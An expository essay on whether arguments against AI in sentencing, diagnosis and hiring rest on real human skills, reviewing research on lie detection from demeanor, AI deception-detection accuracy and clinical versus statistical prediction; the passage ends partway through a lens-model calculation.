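# Objections to AI that rest on weak human abilities, and the choice of a human baseline

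## The objection and what it assumes

Courts, hospitals and employers use AI to help with decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether a defendant should go free before trial, what illness a patient has or which applicant gets an interview. Many critics of this practice appeal to a human skill. They argue that a judge can tell whether a defendant is sorry, a doctor can sense that something is wrong, and a recruiter can size up an applicant. The objection from human ability is that AI should not make a decision because the decision needs a skill that people have and AI lacks, so it makes a claim about people as well as machines.

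John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, gave a well-known version of the objection in his *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, which he devoted to technology and AI. He expected AI to change judges' work a good deal, especially in trial courts, and to help people who cannot afford a lawyer. But he wrote that "machines cannot fully replace key actors in court," and gave sentencing as an example. A defendant may address the judge before hearing the sentence (lawyers call this allocution), and the judge has to gauge whether the defendant is sincere. Roberts wrote that much can depend on a shaking hand, a bead of sweat or "a fleeting break in eye contact." Clues like these make up a person's demeanor, which is how someone looks and sounds while speaking, as distinct from what they say.

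### The argument in four steps

Without the courtroom detail, the argument runs as follows, where A stands for whatever ability is at stake:

1. The decision needs ability A.
2. People have A to a useful degree.
3. AI lacks A, or has less of it.
4. So a person must decide.

The objection works only if people have A "to a useful degree". A judge who detects sincerity no better than chance cannot improve a sentence by trying to detect it, however much sincerity ought to count. If neither people nor AI have A, the decision will be made without it either way, so the choice between them has to rest on something else. The first step is also open to doubt, because a sentencing judge needs to know whether the defendant is sorry, and there may be ways to find out other than watching a face, such as asking whether the defendant has repaid the victim.

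People who make the argument tend to describe the ability vividly and then assume that humans have it. Roberts offered one sentence in support, saying that "most people still trust humans more than machines" to perceive such clues and draw the right inferences from them. His essay's footnotes cite works of history but no study of how well judges read a defendant.

He contrasted legal decisions with line calls in tennis, where the US Open and many other tournaments have replaced line judges with optical technology. He reasoned that the ball either hit the line or did not, whereas legal decisions often involve gray areas. That is a fair point about discretion, since no instrument can measure how severe a sentence ought to be. It applies less well to sincerity, because whether a defendant means an apology is a matter of fact, even if it is also a matter of degree. But nobody can replay the apology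 to check. A line judge could learn of a bad call from the camera, but a judge who mistakes good acting for remorse may never find out.

On trust, Roberts was broadly right that people prefer human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans found automated risk scores for parole unacceptable and 42% found them acceptable. Roberts also mentioned a "human-AI fairness gap," which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied experimentally in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Their participants generally saw human judges as fairer, but in some circumstances rated a robot court as no less fair. These findings all concern how fair or acceptable a procedure seems, and they could hold even if human judges were no more accurate.

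A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that such trust depends on skill at all. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 participants evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions were made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The fairness gap disappeared with a human reviewer, even one who gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny, though among Black liberal participants it only shrank. If people trusted human judges for what the judges perceive, a judge who barely looked should have earned less trust than one who looked hard. The participants seem to have been reassured by the presence of a person.

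### A fuller version, with concessions

Robert Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* makes the case at much greater length. Buckland, a British politician who has also sat as a part-time Crown Court judge, counts "human intuition, emotional intelligence, sheer common sense" among the essentials of a good judge. He thinks AI could handle formulaic matters well, but he would keep people for judgments that draw on experience of life. His model is King Solomon, who had to decide between two women claiming the same child. Solomon proposed to cut the child in two, and he knew the true mother because she would rather give the child up than see it harmed. In Buckland's reading, Solomon assessed the women's credibility by drawing on a shared understanding of human emotion.

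The story is a slightly odd fit for the argument about demeanor. Solomon found the mother by setting up a situation in which a liar and an honest woman would want different things and listening to what each said, not by studying their faces. That takes insight into people, but it is closer to good questioning than to noticing a quivering voice, and a judge could be good at one and hopeless at the other.

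Buckland acknowledges that human judges fail. He cites research in which judges were more lenient after a meal, and other research in which the weather, local sports results and a defendant's mugshot influenced decisions. One American judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another granted it to 88%. He also concedes that a judge can be a "black box," since observers may be unable to tell how the judge chose between competing ideas of fairness.

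Buckland replies that AI has failings too, and that people will find them harder to correct. An AI system that learns from past asylum decisions will learn whatever prejudice went into them. Companies may keep their code secret, and one programmer's misreading of a law can affect many people before anyone notices. Judges, by contrast, work in public, and higher courts can review their decisions. These are serious points, but they support relying on human judges because others can catch their mistakes. They don't show that intuition gets the answer right, and Buckland gives no figure for how often it does.

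Some judges put the claim more bluntly. Smith's *The Human Element in the Age of AI* reports on a panel of American judges at a 2025 conference held by Everlaw, a legal software company. Victoria Kolakowski, a California judge, said she could not imagine a machine deciding questions of fact in the near future, because a human has to work out "what's real and what's not." Earlier in the same session, while discussing fabricated video, she had raised as a problem that "we tend to believe what our eyes show us."

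### The same argument in medicine and hiring

Natasha Chida directs the medical residency program at Johns Hopkins Hospital. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (2026), she recalls a patient with abdominal pain whom she saw as a student. Chida suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor noticed that the patient was looking at the ground, asked what was worrying her, and learned that the patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. The supervisor told Chida afterwards, "You get a feel for it." Chida writes that AI tools "can't feel."

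Her view of what AI lacks is more careful than that line suggests. She accepts that AI can process symptoms, test results and even facial expressions once it has them, but argues that it cannot decide what deserves attention before the data exist. Her evidence that doctors can do this is the anecdote, in which her supervisor noticed the patient's fear and Chida herself missed it. The supervisor's attention led to a conversation about the patient's fears and her future cancer screening, which was surely worth having, but it did not change the student's leading diagnosis. Chida also says that many doctors no longer have time to observe their patients in this way, so the ability she describes may be real but absent from an ordinary appointment.

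The American Medical Association takes a similar position. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quoted its chief executive, John Whyte, who called medicine "an art" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want treatment from a language model. Like Roberts, he was appealing to what people want. Owens presented his remarks alongside an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosing patients and choosing treatments.

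The clearest recent statement of the objection in hiring is *AI didn't fix hiring. It built a bigger black hole* (Warnock, 2026). Katie Warnock, who runs a staffing firm and has recruited for more than 20 years, describes noticing what a candidate leaves out and "hearing something in her voice that tells you she is the one." She says this knowledge comes from years of watching placements succeed and fail, and that "you cannot download it."

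Warnock planned to test an AI interviewing platform for 90 days but gave up early, partly because its scores did not match what she saw in the same candidates. The mismatch shows only that she or the software was wrong about those candidates. To find out which, someone would have to hire people whom she and the software had rated differently and see how they did. Warnock also complained that strong candidates dropped out when they met a bot. That is a better argument against the platform, though it still relies on her judgment of who was strong, and it does not depend on hearing something in a voice.

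Claims about human skill are often mixed with other claims. Thomas Ioele, the head of a recruitment company, told Mills (2026), in *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*, that people must still assess an applicant's motivation, fit and long-term potential, and in the same interview he spoke of empathy and trust. A study can test a claim of skill, which is that a person will get the answer right more often than AI would. A claim about accountability or dignity concerns who should answer for a decision and what we owe the person it affects, so it can hold even where AI is more accurate. Two doctors argue this about treatment decisions in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

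### The case against

Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) attacks the idea that judges can tell whether a witness is credible by watching the witness's face. It says the common law has used this method for four hundred years and calls it "roughly as reliable as reading tea leaves." The text, published on a legal blog, is the opening speech in favor of the motion "This house would rather be judged by a robot," debated at the Matrix Media Law Conference in London in November 2026. Partly as a joke, the byline credits the AI model Claude, "as told to" Zoe McCallum, a lawyer at Matrix.

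This was a debate speech and, according to a closing note, its views are not necessarily those of either author. It exaggerates in places, as debaters often do. It opens with the finding about judges and lunch, but notes in a footnote that other researchers dispute this finding and think the effect is smaller than first reported. The line about tea leaves is also a slight exaggeration, since people in experiments correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

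The speech concedes that judging credibility "remains an area for AI improvement." It adds that AI is getting better at recognizing faces and evaluating emotions, but neither is the same as judging credibility. A system might detect that a witness is afraid without being able to tell whether the witness fears being caught or being disbelieved. So the speech weakens the premise that people can judge credibility, but it doesn't show that AI can.

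### How to measure the ability

Settling these questions requires some basic measures of accuracy. One is chance level, the score expected from guessing. If half of 100 statements are lies, someone who tosses a coin for each will be right about 50 times, so a score of 52 is barely better than guessing.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present, and it can make a useless method look excellent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives the example of arrestees of whom fewer than 5% reoffend. A rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but never finds a reoffender. When the base rate is low, even a method that works can be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose that 5 of 100 defendants are faking remorse, and that a judge classifies both the fakers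 and the sincere correctly 80% of the time. The judge will catch 4 of the 5 fakers but also disbelieve 19 of the 95 sincere defendants, so 19 of the 23 defendants the judge disbelieves are sincere.

For this reason researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). For a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, this is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial, which is better than guessing but far from perfect.

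In hiring the usual measure is validity, the correlation between a selection score and later performance, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Take an interview with a validity of 0.3 and two applicants chosen at random. If scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the applicant with the higher score will turn out to be the better worker about 60% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.3)}{\pi} \approx 0.60$$

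Errors also come in two kinds, bias and noise. Bias is error in one direction, as when every judge in a court gives a year more than the offense deserves. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. If one judge would give a defendant two years too many and another would give two years too few, their average is right, but the defendant gets the wrong sentence from either judge. Buckland's asylum figures look like a large amount of noise, although the two judges heard different applicants, so differences between the cases could explain some of the gap.

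Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use "noise" a little more widely, for anything irrelevant or barely informative that sways a judge, and their model shows where the disagreement about demeanor lies. A risk tool makes a prediction from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal record. A judge makes one from more material:

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{tool}} = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_{\text{judge}} = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

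Here U is real information that the tool never receives, and ε is noise. In Roberts's argument, the shaking hand belongs to U. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put demeanor in ε, along with fatigue, but they put expressions of remorse in U, even though a judge sees remorse largely through demeanor. They assume this sorting and do not test it. Watching the defendant makes a judge's prediction more accurate only if U adds more accuracy than ε takes away.

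## Judging truthfulness from demeanor

Psychologists have measured how much watching and listening to a speaker helps people judge whether the speaker is lying. In a typical experiment, some volunteers lie or tell the truth about matters such as whether they cheated in a quiz or what they think of a friend. Other volunteers watch the recordings and decide who lied. The experimenters know who lied, which a judge in a courtroom seldom does.

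Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished documents in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying. The analysis excluded studies in which the judges had training, a polygraph or any earlier acquaintance with the speaker. On average, people were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. The gap between truths and lies reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge too many statements true. People called about 56% of statements true, although only half were true in most of the experiments.

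Average accuracy varies surprisingly little between samples, ranging from 50% to 58% in the middle half. One sample averaged 73% and another 31%, but such extreme results came from studies with few judgments, and the averages approach 54% as the number of judgments grows. Researchers occasionally report rates of around 70%, which Bond and DePaulo think are most likely due to luck.

### Why watching helps so little

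People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may not give off many. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying. According to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), nearly 75% of those cues had no relation to lying, and most of the others had a weak one. Liars did not reliably avert their gaze, fidget or blush more than honest people. Their voices were a little higher and their pupils a little wider. They also talked for less time, gave fewer details and told stories that made slightly less sense.

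Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other by comparing people's verdicts in experiments with how the speakers had behaved. People mostly disbelieved speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59 with being judged a liar) or ambivalent (0.49), and the cues that swayed them were by and large the ones that had some real connection to lying. Eye contact mattered little (−0.15), even though averted gaze was the sign of lying that people named most often in 51 of 58 countries surveyed. Surveys had seemed to show that people use the wrong signs, but people may not know which signs sway them.

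Hartwig and Bond then split accuracy into three parts, using a method called the lens model:

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = R_{\text{lying}} \times R_{\text{verdict}} \times G$$

$$0.21 = 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

The left side is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar. On the right, the first term measures how well a speaker's behavior predicts lying, and the second measures how well that behavior predicts people's verdicts. G measures how closely those two predictions agree, so it would be low if people relied on the wrong cues. G is 0.93, close to its maximum of 1, so a perfect choice of cues would raise the correlation on the left only from 0.21 to 0.23. Applying those cues with perfect consistency as well would raise it only to 0.36. By comparison, across 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, the available cues predicted the truth with a correlation of 0.80.

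Hartwig and Bond did not measure G directly. They calculated it from the other three numbers, assuming that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. If those errors are as closely related as they are in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Wrong cues could then matter more, but the faintness of the cues would still be the larger problem.

Bond and DePaulo found that people who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and that people who could see only the speaker's face had practically no ability to tell lies from truths. People's modest success in the other experiments seems to have come from what they could hear, which gives little reason to hope that judges can be trained to read faces.

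### Experience, talent and being in the room

College students made most of these judgments, and they may not be representative of experienced judges. But Bond and DePaulo also had results for 2,842 people whose work should make them good at detecting lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, experts and laypeople judged the same statements. The experts did very slightly worse, but chance could easily explain the difference. Across the wider literature, experts were more suspicious, believing 52% of statements while others believed 56%.

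There also doesn't seem to be a gifted minority whom courts could recruit. Hartwig and Bond cite a 2008 analysis which found that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. The tests are short, so people can get impressive scores by chance. In a typical study, 41 people judge 16 statements each. If they all had the same 54% chance of judging each statement correctly, about one of the 41 would still get 13 or more right, and might believe they had a talent for detecting lies.

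Experiments suggest that a judge loses little when a witness appears by video, though lawyers sometimes worry about this. In Bond and DePaulo's direct comparisons, people judged truthfulness about equally well from video with sound, sound alone, and a written transcript. Bogaard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 246 people, who watched, heard or read eight accounts of a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. The researchers had predicted that the people who watched would do worst, but they found no significant difference between the groups.

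Talking to the speaker face to face doesn't help much either. In 11 experiments, people who spoke with a possible liar were not significantly better at detecting lies than people who looked on. They were more trusting, though: across the literature, people believed 65% of what a conversation partner told them, while onlookers believed about 56%. None of these studies compared judgments of the same witness in person and on a courtroom screen. Still, if people judge as well from a transcript as from a full recording, a decent camera seems unlikely to hide anything that would help them.

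### What 54% means for a thousand statements

The 54% accuracy figure applies when half the statements are lies. Suppose a court hears 1,000 statements and 200 of them are lies. At the rates Bond and DePaulo found, a judge will disbelieve 94 of the 200 liars (47%) and 312 of the 800 truthful speakers (39%). Of the 406 people the judge disbelieves, 23% are lying. The judge will be right about 582 of the 1,000 statements (58%), while someone who believed every statement would be right about 800 (80%).

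The judge's suspicion is therefore very weak evidence. In terms of odds, it multiplies the odds of a lie by the ratio of the two flagging rates:

$$\frac{200}{800} \times \frac{0.47}{0.39} \approx 0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.30$$

When the judge disbelieves a speaker, the probability that the speaker is lying rises only from 20% to 23% (odds of 0.30 to 1). The judge's trust is just as uninformative, since it raises the probability that the speaker is telling the truth only from 80% to 82%.

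The calculation assumes that the judge catches the same shares of lies and truths whatever the proportion of lies. Most of the experiments couldn't test this because they used equal numbers of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo make the same assumption in a similar projection but doubt that it holds exactly, since both judges and liars have hunches about how common lying is in a given place. A judge who expected honesty would flag fewer people and score closer to 80%. But the improvement would come from giving up on spotting liars, because judges tell lies from truths so poorly that getting the highest score would mean believing practically everyone.

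Courts cannot do that, because believing a liar may send an innocent person to prison. They may reasonably accept a lower score to catch more lies. But given these numbers, a judge's impression is not enough to settle the matter.

### In defense of human judges

Bond and DePaulo object to the common conclusion that people have no ability at all to tell lies from truths. They also expressed the result as a standardized difference, d, of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. The ability is real but small, and d makes it look larger because it measures the ability relative to how much people differ in it, and they hardly differ. A related measure, d′, measures how far apart lies and truths appear to the people judging them. It was 0.24, which would allow a judge to get at most 55% right when half the statements are lies. This converts to an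 AUC of about 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5.

A second defense is that laboratory lies are trivial. A guilty defendant has far more to fear than a student who fibs about a friend, and the fear may show. Motivation did make lies slightly easier to tell from truths (d = 0.17) in 20 studies that varied how much the speakers wanted to be believed. But across the whole literature, people's accuracy was 53% with unmotivated speakers and 54% with motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy also stays within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies.

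Motivation to be believed also makes speakers look less honest, whether or not they are lying. On silent video, people believed 54% of unmotivated speakers but only 47% of motivated ones. This ought to worry courts, because few people want to be believed more than an innocent defendant does.

A much stronger objection is that these experiments remove most of what a court would use, as Bond and DePaulo concede. When people recall how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behavior at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A court has documents, other witnesses, cross-examination and more time.

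People judge truthfulness more accurately when researchers give them some context. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave people background about the situation to check a speaker's story against. These people were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people without the background.

Skilled questioning also helps. Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, trained police recruits to hold back evidence until late in an interview. Suppose the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase whose contents were stolen. An untrained interviewer may begin by mentioning the fingerprints, which lets a guilty suspect invent an innocent explanation for them. A trained interviewer first asks for a full account, then asks questions that would prompt an innocent person to mention the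 briefcase, before revealing the fingerprints. Guilty suspects tend to avoid mentioning the briefcase and so contradict what the police already know. The trained recruits judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained recruits.

Other methods are less accurate than that. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) puts human accuracy at around 70% with such interviews or with checklists for analyzing a statement's content, and adds that many people consider 70% too low for serious use. But 70% is far better than 54%, and the improvement comes from comparing what people say with what is known. A judge who knows the case file and asks good questions may well deserve some confidence.

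### What courts make of demeanor

American law nevertheless relies heavily on watching the witness. Jurors are the "sole judges" of whether a witness is believable, and Bond and DePaulo quote model instructions for federal juries that tell them to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand." Courts generally keep out lie-detection machines and experts on deception. Appeal courts also defer to trial judges partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court explained that only the trial judge can be aware of the changes in demeanor and tone of voice that affect whether a listener believes the witness.

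The English Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *SS (Sri Lanka) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018). An asylum seeker complained that the judge who had heard his evidence took too long to produce a decision. Such delays can cause a judge to forget how a witness came across, but Lord Justice Leggatt was not much concerned about that. He wrote that it is "usually unreliable and often dangerous" to infer from demeanor whether a witness is telling the truth. He accepted that judges may be unable to ignore demeanor altogether, but thought that giving it significant weight invites prejudice, especially when judge and witness come from different cultures. He preferred to look at whether the account was consistent with itself and with the other evidence.

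That advice fits the research well. It is also easier to follow in a written judgment than in a jury room, where nobody has to give reasons.

### Whether remorse is different

Roberts's example was a defendant asking for mercy, which is not quite the task in the experiments. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which people judged emotions, so their 54% does not cover remorse. A defendant who says "I'm sorry" is describing a feeling, which may show in ways that facts about a stolen briefcase do not. A judge at sentencing may also have read a long report on the defendant's life.

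Judging remorse is probably harder than detecting ordinary lies, though. Almost every defendant has a motive to seem sorry, and the wish to be believed makes honest people look dishonest. There is also less other evidence to go on. A document can show where a defendant was on a given day, but not whether he regrets what he did. The closest evidence is conduct, such as confessing before being caught, which a judge can learn about from the file.

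The direct evidence on remorse is sparse. Susan Bandes, a law professor, concluded in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016) that there was no evidence that anyone could evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom, and some evidence that race and other improper factors affect these evaluations. For *So You're Sorry?* (2014), Zhong and colleagues interviewed 23 criminal judges, who varied widely in how they thought remorse should be assessed. This variation adds noise, because two judges who look for different things will sometimes disagree about the same defendant, though it doesn't necessarily mean that all of them were bad at assessing remorse.

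The most encouraging study for Roberts's side is ten Brinke and colleagues' *Crocodile Tears* (2012). The researchers filmed 31 students describing their own real misdeeds, one with genuine remorse and another with fake remorse, and coded almost 300,000 frames of video. When faking, the students showed a wider range of emotions, moved from one emotion to another more often without returning to a neutral face, and hesitated more when they spoke. Fake remorse may therefore have detectable signs. But finding them took a frame-by-frame analysis, and a judge who watches once, at normal speed, may notice none of them. Students recalling old misdeeds in a laboratory are also very different from a defendant who has rehearsed a statement with a lawyer.

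### AI on the same task

If people are this bad at detecting lies, AI doesn't have to be very good to beat them, but general-purpose models have mostly failed to. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. The model did best, with 57.7% accuracy, on people describing their feelings about friends. It judged that more than three-quarters of the people who denied cheating were lying. People score over 70% on one set of interviews, but the model's accuracy on that set fell to 15.9% when the share of liars matched the share found in real life.

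In one of the studies, the model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a summary from Michigan State University). A vendor could truthfully advertise that such a tool catches six lies in seven. Among the 1,000 statements, though, it would flag 172 of the 200 liars and 644 of the 800 truthful people. It would do worse than the human judge on two measures. Only 21% of the people it flagged would be lying, barely more than the 20% among all the speakers, and it would be right about only 33% of the statements.

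Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash have not done much better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 written statements, half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average, though these models had only the text to judge from.

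In the same experiment, Markowitz and Levine tested whether expert knowledge would help. They instructed the models in seven theories of deception, and in half the runs also let them look up passages from the scientific works behind each theory. The passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory changed how readily the models accused people of lying but did little to improve their accuracy. They believed 32% of statements with one theory and 88% with another, while average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

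Judging demeanor requires video, and general models appear to do no better with it. In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on four sets of clips. It averaged 47% and scored 40% on clips from real trials, worse than a coin flip. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on three sets, one of which Song and colleagues also used, and it scored between 54% and 66%. None of these tests used the strongest models available by late 2026, so they may understate what a general model can now do.

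Models trained for this task do better. Song and colleagues started with a small open model that scored 49% and trained it to describe a speaker's words, face and voice in turn, then look for conflicts between them. The trained model averaged 74%, and scored about 70% on two sets of clips that it had not trained on. That is well above what people manage without help. Huang and colleagues' own system did less well, scoring between 61% and 73% on the kinds of clips it had trained on and about 60% on unfamiliar kinds.

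Scores like these depend on what is in the test. Huang and colleagues also collected clips from four countries' versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game in which one contestant tells the truth about their profession and two impostors lie. Their system averaged 63% when they trained and tested it on the same country, and 58% when they tested it on a different one. But a program that called every contestant a liar would be right 67% of the time.

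The clips from real trials have another weakness. Researchers can't know for certain who lied in a courtroom, so they often have to infer it from the court's decision. A program that does well on such clips may have learned to match courts' decisions, including the mistaken ones.

The best-supported results come from programs that ignore demeanor and analyze only the words. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a language model on people's true and false statements about their weekend plans, and it classified about 67% of new ones correctly. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 such programs and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. People using structured checklists do about as well,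 and the programs' accuracy has hardly improved over 25 years of progress in computing. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so this study also leaves out the newest models.

Even the 74.4% figure may be too high. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth could be fully checked, and fewer than a quarter of the programs were tested on independent data. Accuracy in those tests fell by up to 5 percentage points on average, and in some earlier studies it fell to chance when a program trained on one kind of lie was tested on another. The most common test material is hotel reviews. The genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program can score well by learning to tell those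 two groups of writers apart.

Suppose, generously, that such a program classifies 74.4% of both truths and lies correctly. The table compares it with the alternatives on the same 1,000 statements, 200 of which are lies.

| Who decides | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of those flagged who are lying | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at Bond and DePaulo's rates | 94 | 312 | 23% | 58% |
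| Gemini 1.5 Flash, in one study by Markowitz and Levine | 172 | 644 | 21% | 33% |
| A text program at Loconte and colleagues' average | 149 | 205 | 42% | 74% |
| Someone who believes everyone | 0 | 0 | – | 80% |

The text program is clearly better than the unaided human judge because it catches more liars and wrongly accuses fewer honest people, at least if nobody overrules it. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate program's results worse. Even so, more than half of the people the program flags are telling the truth. Real programs can adjust somewhat when one kind of statement is more common, but not enough. When 90% of statements are of one kind, Loconte and colleagues estimate that programs average 83.6% accuracy, while a program that always gave the more common answer would score 90%.

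## Clinical intuition against statistical rules

People are bad at detecting lies by watching because lies leave such faint traces. Doctors and psychologists usually have more to go on, including test results, a patient's history and what they notice when they meet the patient. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula makes better predictions from the same information about a person.

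Meehl used the term "clinical judgment" for cases where people combine information in their heads, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. The term covers the judgments of parole boards and admissions committees as well as those of doctors. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines the information and always gives the same output for the same input. Either a computer program or a clerk adding up points on a form can apply the rule.

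### Noticing and combining

Meehl's question doesn't challenge experts' ability to observe, because a formula can use any observation that someone writes down. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study by Wittman of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale predicted outcomes from 30 items in patients' social history and psychiatric examination. Some items were very impressionistic, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral" in the psychoanalytic sense. Psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference. In the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right about roughly 81% of the 343 patients and the staff about 45%, even though the staff's expectations probably biased the later outcome ratings in the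 staff's favor.

A doctor may notice something that no instrument records, as Chida's supervisor did when the patient looked at the ground. An objection to AI that rests on this ability doesn't show that the doctor should also weigh the evidence. The prediction may be more accurate if the doctor enters the observation on a form and lets a rule combine it with everything else.

### The record

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age and number of previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided.

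In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with a formula that predicted students' grades from their high school record and an aptitude score. The counselors had both of these, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Even with this extra information, they predicted women's grades only as accurately as the formula did, and men's grades less accurately.

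*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, in medicine, psychology, education, criminal justice and business. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In an early report of the same analysis, Grove and Meehl counted one side as better only if the difference was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly tied in another 64, and the experts did better in 8, or 6%. Other ways of counting raised the experts' share to as much as 16%.

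The experts had an advantage in most of the studies, because they had all the information that went into the formula and more. In no study did the formula have more information than they did. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts reliably won, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that meeting the person gives humans their advantage.

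*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) reached a similar result from 67 mental health studies spanning 56 years. Across the 48 comparisons in the most rigorous group, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Clinicians were clearly more accurate in about one comparison in ten.

It is more accurate to say that formulas seldom lose to experts than to say, as people often do, that formulas beat them, because nearly half of the 136 studies were ties. A tie favors the formula mainly because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

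Recent medical research is more favorable to doctors. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of patient outcomes with those of statistical models. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favored the models, 35 favored the clinicians and 58 showed no significant difference. The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration, which is whether outcomes given a 20% risk happen 20% of the time. A doctor can therefore be good at judging which of two patients is at higher risk but wrong about how high either risk is.

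The review found a high risk of bias in 39 of the 41 studies, so it can't overturn the older result. But it shows that a doctor who has examined a patient is harder to outperform than a psychologist reading a test profile, and that a formula's advantage depends on which formula is used. Hospitals that buy a prediction model should compare it with their own staff before assuming that it will do better.

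### Why rules win

A person's judgment of the same case changes from day to day. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) attributed this to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, and tested a way to remove the variation. He used a study in which 29 clinical psychologists had judged, from MMPI profiles alone, whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The MMPI is a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgments, then used it in place of the psychologist.

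Each copy was built only from the judgments of the person it replaced, without the correct diagnoses, yet 86% of the copies were more accurate than their originals. When Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still better. But the average correlation with the true diagnosis rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31.

The lens model, which Hartwig and Bond used to study lie detection, shows where the gain comes from. In its full form it gives the difference in accuracy between copy and clinician:

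$$\Delta = G\,R_e\,(1 - R_s) \;-\; C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$$0.03 \approx (0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.23) - (0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64)$$

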